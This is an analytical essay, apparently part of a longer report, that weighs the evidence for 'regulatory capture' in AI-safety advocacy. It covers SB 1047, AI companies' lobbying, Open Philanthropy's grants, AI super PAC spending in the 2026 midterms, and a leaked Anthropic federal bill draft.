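"Techno-optimist" is a reasonable description of Gorrell's signed work. He signed many issues of a newsletter about how well technology was going, and his comments on fusion and embryo screening fit the label. The label is less informative about his view of AI safety, because many people who fear advanced AI are just as enthusiastic about fusion. It suits The White Pill better than Pirate Wires as a whole, given Solana's complaints about technology without a purpose.

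"Moral panic" is Andreessen's phrase, and there is no record of Gorrell using it. Gorrell's term "doomerism" also implies that the fear is excessive, but it doesn't include a theory of how campaigners and the press spread it. "Moral panic" doesn't quite fit what Solana described either, because a moral panic spreads through the public, and he was describing a small, insular group that had taken control of a company's board.

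## Does the evidence support the charge of regulatory capture?

The evidence supports parts of the charge. "Regulatory capture" gets used for at least three accusations, though, and each needs different proof.

One accusation is that someone who campaigns for a rule stands to profit from it. A critic would need to show that the person has a stake, that the rule would make that stake more valuable and, ideally, that the person helped shape the rule. Another is that large AI companies use safety rules to shut out rivals. A critic would need evidence that the companies want the rules and that compliance would hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. A third is that a network of donors steers policy. Grants alone can't establish this, because donors mostly fund people who already agree with them. The critic would have to show that officials did something they wouldn't have done without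 the money.

Gorrell's article is relevant only to the question of personal profit. He mentions Open Philanthropy's grants in passing, but the donor accusation is more prominent in the other Pirate Wires piece, on Wiener's defence of the bill. That piece calls Open Philanthropy "EA's money arm" and says CAIS already had the grants when Wiener turned to it.

### What AI companies said about SB 1047

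Most of the large developers publicly opposed SB 1047, which weakens the charge that they wanted it as a barrier against competitors. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta objected that it put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, and it feared being held responsible for what people did with them.

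The exceptions were xAI and, eventually and with reservations, Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called the bill a "tough call" but said California should probably pass it. Competing with OpenAI may have given him a motive, but the bill would have applied to xAI too once it trained a large enough model, and Musk said he had favoured AI regulation for over 20 years.

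The best case that the bill would have helped big companies came from an investor who opposed it. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while startups would have to pay for expensive outside counsel. Many regulations do have this effect, because companies with more revenue can bear a fixed cost more easily. But the firm also told Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor" had raised concerns about the bill. These statements don't flatly contradict each other, since companies can dislike a rule that would hurt their rivals even more. Still, it would be strange for nearly all the companies that supposedly stood to benefit to lobby against the bill.

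OpenAI's letter does leave room for the suspicion that the company wanted federal rules because it expected them to be more lenient. It supported federal bills, including one to give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. But seeking lenient regulation would be nearly the opposite of using strict safety rules to keep competitors out.

### Anthropic and the August amendments

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to a senior member of the Assembly, offering to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, do much less enforcement before any harm occurred, and drop the proposed Frontier Model Division. Three weeks later legislators scrapped the Division and loosened the legal standard for developers. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This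 controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

So a company that the bill would have regulated got some of it rewritten. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complained that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. His complaint fairly describes unequal access, since a university lab can't usually get a state senator to rework his bill in three weeks.

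However, the amendments mostly made the bill lighter for everyone it covered, including Anthropic's rivals, which doesn't fit a plan to raise other companies' costs. Anthropic also didn't get everything it wanted. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and the version it had asked for. It still objected to the whistleblower protections, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors. It concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it wasn't certain.

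One passage in that letter fits the capture theory better. Anthropic said that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety policies like the ones the bill would require, and that some other companies didn't. A law that requires what a company already does costs that company less than it costs competitors who have to start. That's a plausible motive, but Google and OpenAI had the same advantage and opposed the bill anyway.

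### The donor network

Up to a point, the evidence supports the donor accusation better than the theory about big companies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Some fellows worked for the people drafting AI rules. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that Horizon ran the programme independently and didn't tell its fellows what policies to push.

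Politico showed that the network had access. A legislator with few staff who understand AI will depend heavily on those who do, and a fellow can advance a funder's concerns without taking orders if the programme attracts people who already share them. But access isn't the same as control, and Congress passed no major law on AI risk in the year that followed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener was still complaining about Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology.

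The network seems to have had more effect on the executive branch. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. This is the strongest evidence for the accusation about donors, because it connects a grantee to the text of a policy. But no one has shown that the grants changed RAND's advice, or that the White House would have left out the provisions RAND helped draft without its involvement.

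In California, the grants to CAIS probably helped produce SB 1047, although Wiener made the first approach. Funding expertise that a politician seeks out is influence, but most advocacy groups in any field work that way.

### The money on the other side

Donors who wanted less regulation were also spending heavily by the 2026 midterm elections. Much of this money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports from federal filings that the network had received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and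 his wife Anna.

Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and most of its known money comes from Anthropic, an AI company that has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go to elections. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that condition matters, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, it passed about $24 million to super PACs, and a gift that pays for lobbying frees other gifts for campaigns.

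AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger figure of $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations instead of spending. It found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

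The networks got little for their spending. The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result probably pleased neither network. In November Leading the Future lost its biggest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million in South Carolina. The networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money had paid for one ad praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

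These sums make it hard to single out AI safety as the cause with rich backers. Anthropic's critics also have much more evidence for their accusation than they did in 2024, when the company was a late and lukewarm supporter of one state bill. Two years later it was paying tens of millions of dollars to a group that campaigns for regulation.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the leaked bill

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made that accusation in October 2025, before most of the money arrived. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging startups. The same week, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, questioned the motives of safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025)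 summarised both men as claiming that some advocates served either themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told Zeff that the claims were an attempt to intimidate critics.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month that startups were among its most important customers, and pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the claim about startups, since a law can do little to harm companies it doesn't cover, but a weaker one to the general charge, because a company can shape regulation to suit itself without harming startups.

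A year later, many of the people Sacks thought Anthropic was helping were among its critics. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

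The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it was under existing law. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company defended the bill as a whole, saying that the bill put into law proposals the company had been making openly since June.

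The draft fits poorly with Sacks's theory, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals with safety rules would be unlikely to propose a weaker bill than the one Congress already had. But it is good evidence for the older, more ordinary kind of capture, in which an industry helps write lenient rules for itself. Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine the AI companies, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who hope to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Gorrell's worry about who profits from AI safety checks applies at least as well here as it did to Gray Swan.

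### What motives can't settle

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake, so ignoring interested parties would leave very few people to listen to. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan had no bearing on whether an AI model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

Some people have also warned about AI when it was against their financial interest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who believes AI could contribute to human extinction, quit OpenAI in 2024, when the company was making departing employees promise not to criticise it or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. He refused to sign, and OpenAI later dropped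 the terms. Greed is a poor explanation for either resignation, but Coxon and Kokotajlo could still be wrong about the risk.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter shows why claims by interested parties need checking. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI companies when it told Wiener that his bill would soon cover many startups. As evidence, it said that at least three models already exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 computing operations. But the bill applied that threshold only to retraining a model already above the main threshold of 10^26, and the firm was counting the computing power used to train models from scratch. The firm had a stronger objection to making executives swear, under penalty of perjury, to estimates of risks that nobody could measure precisely. Legislators removed the perjury penalty two weeks later.
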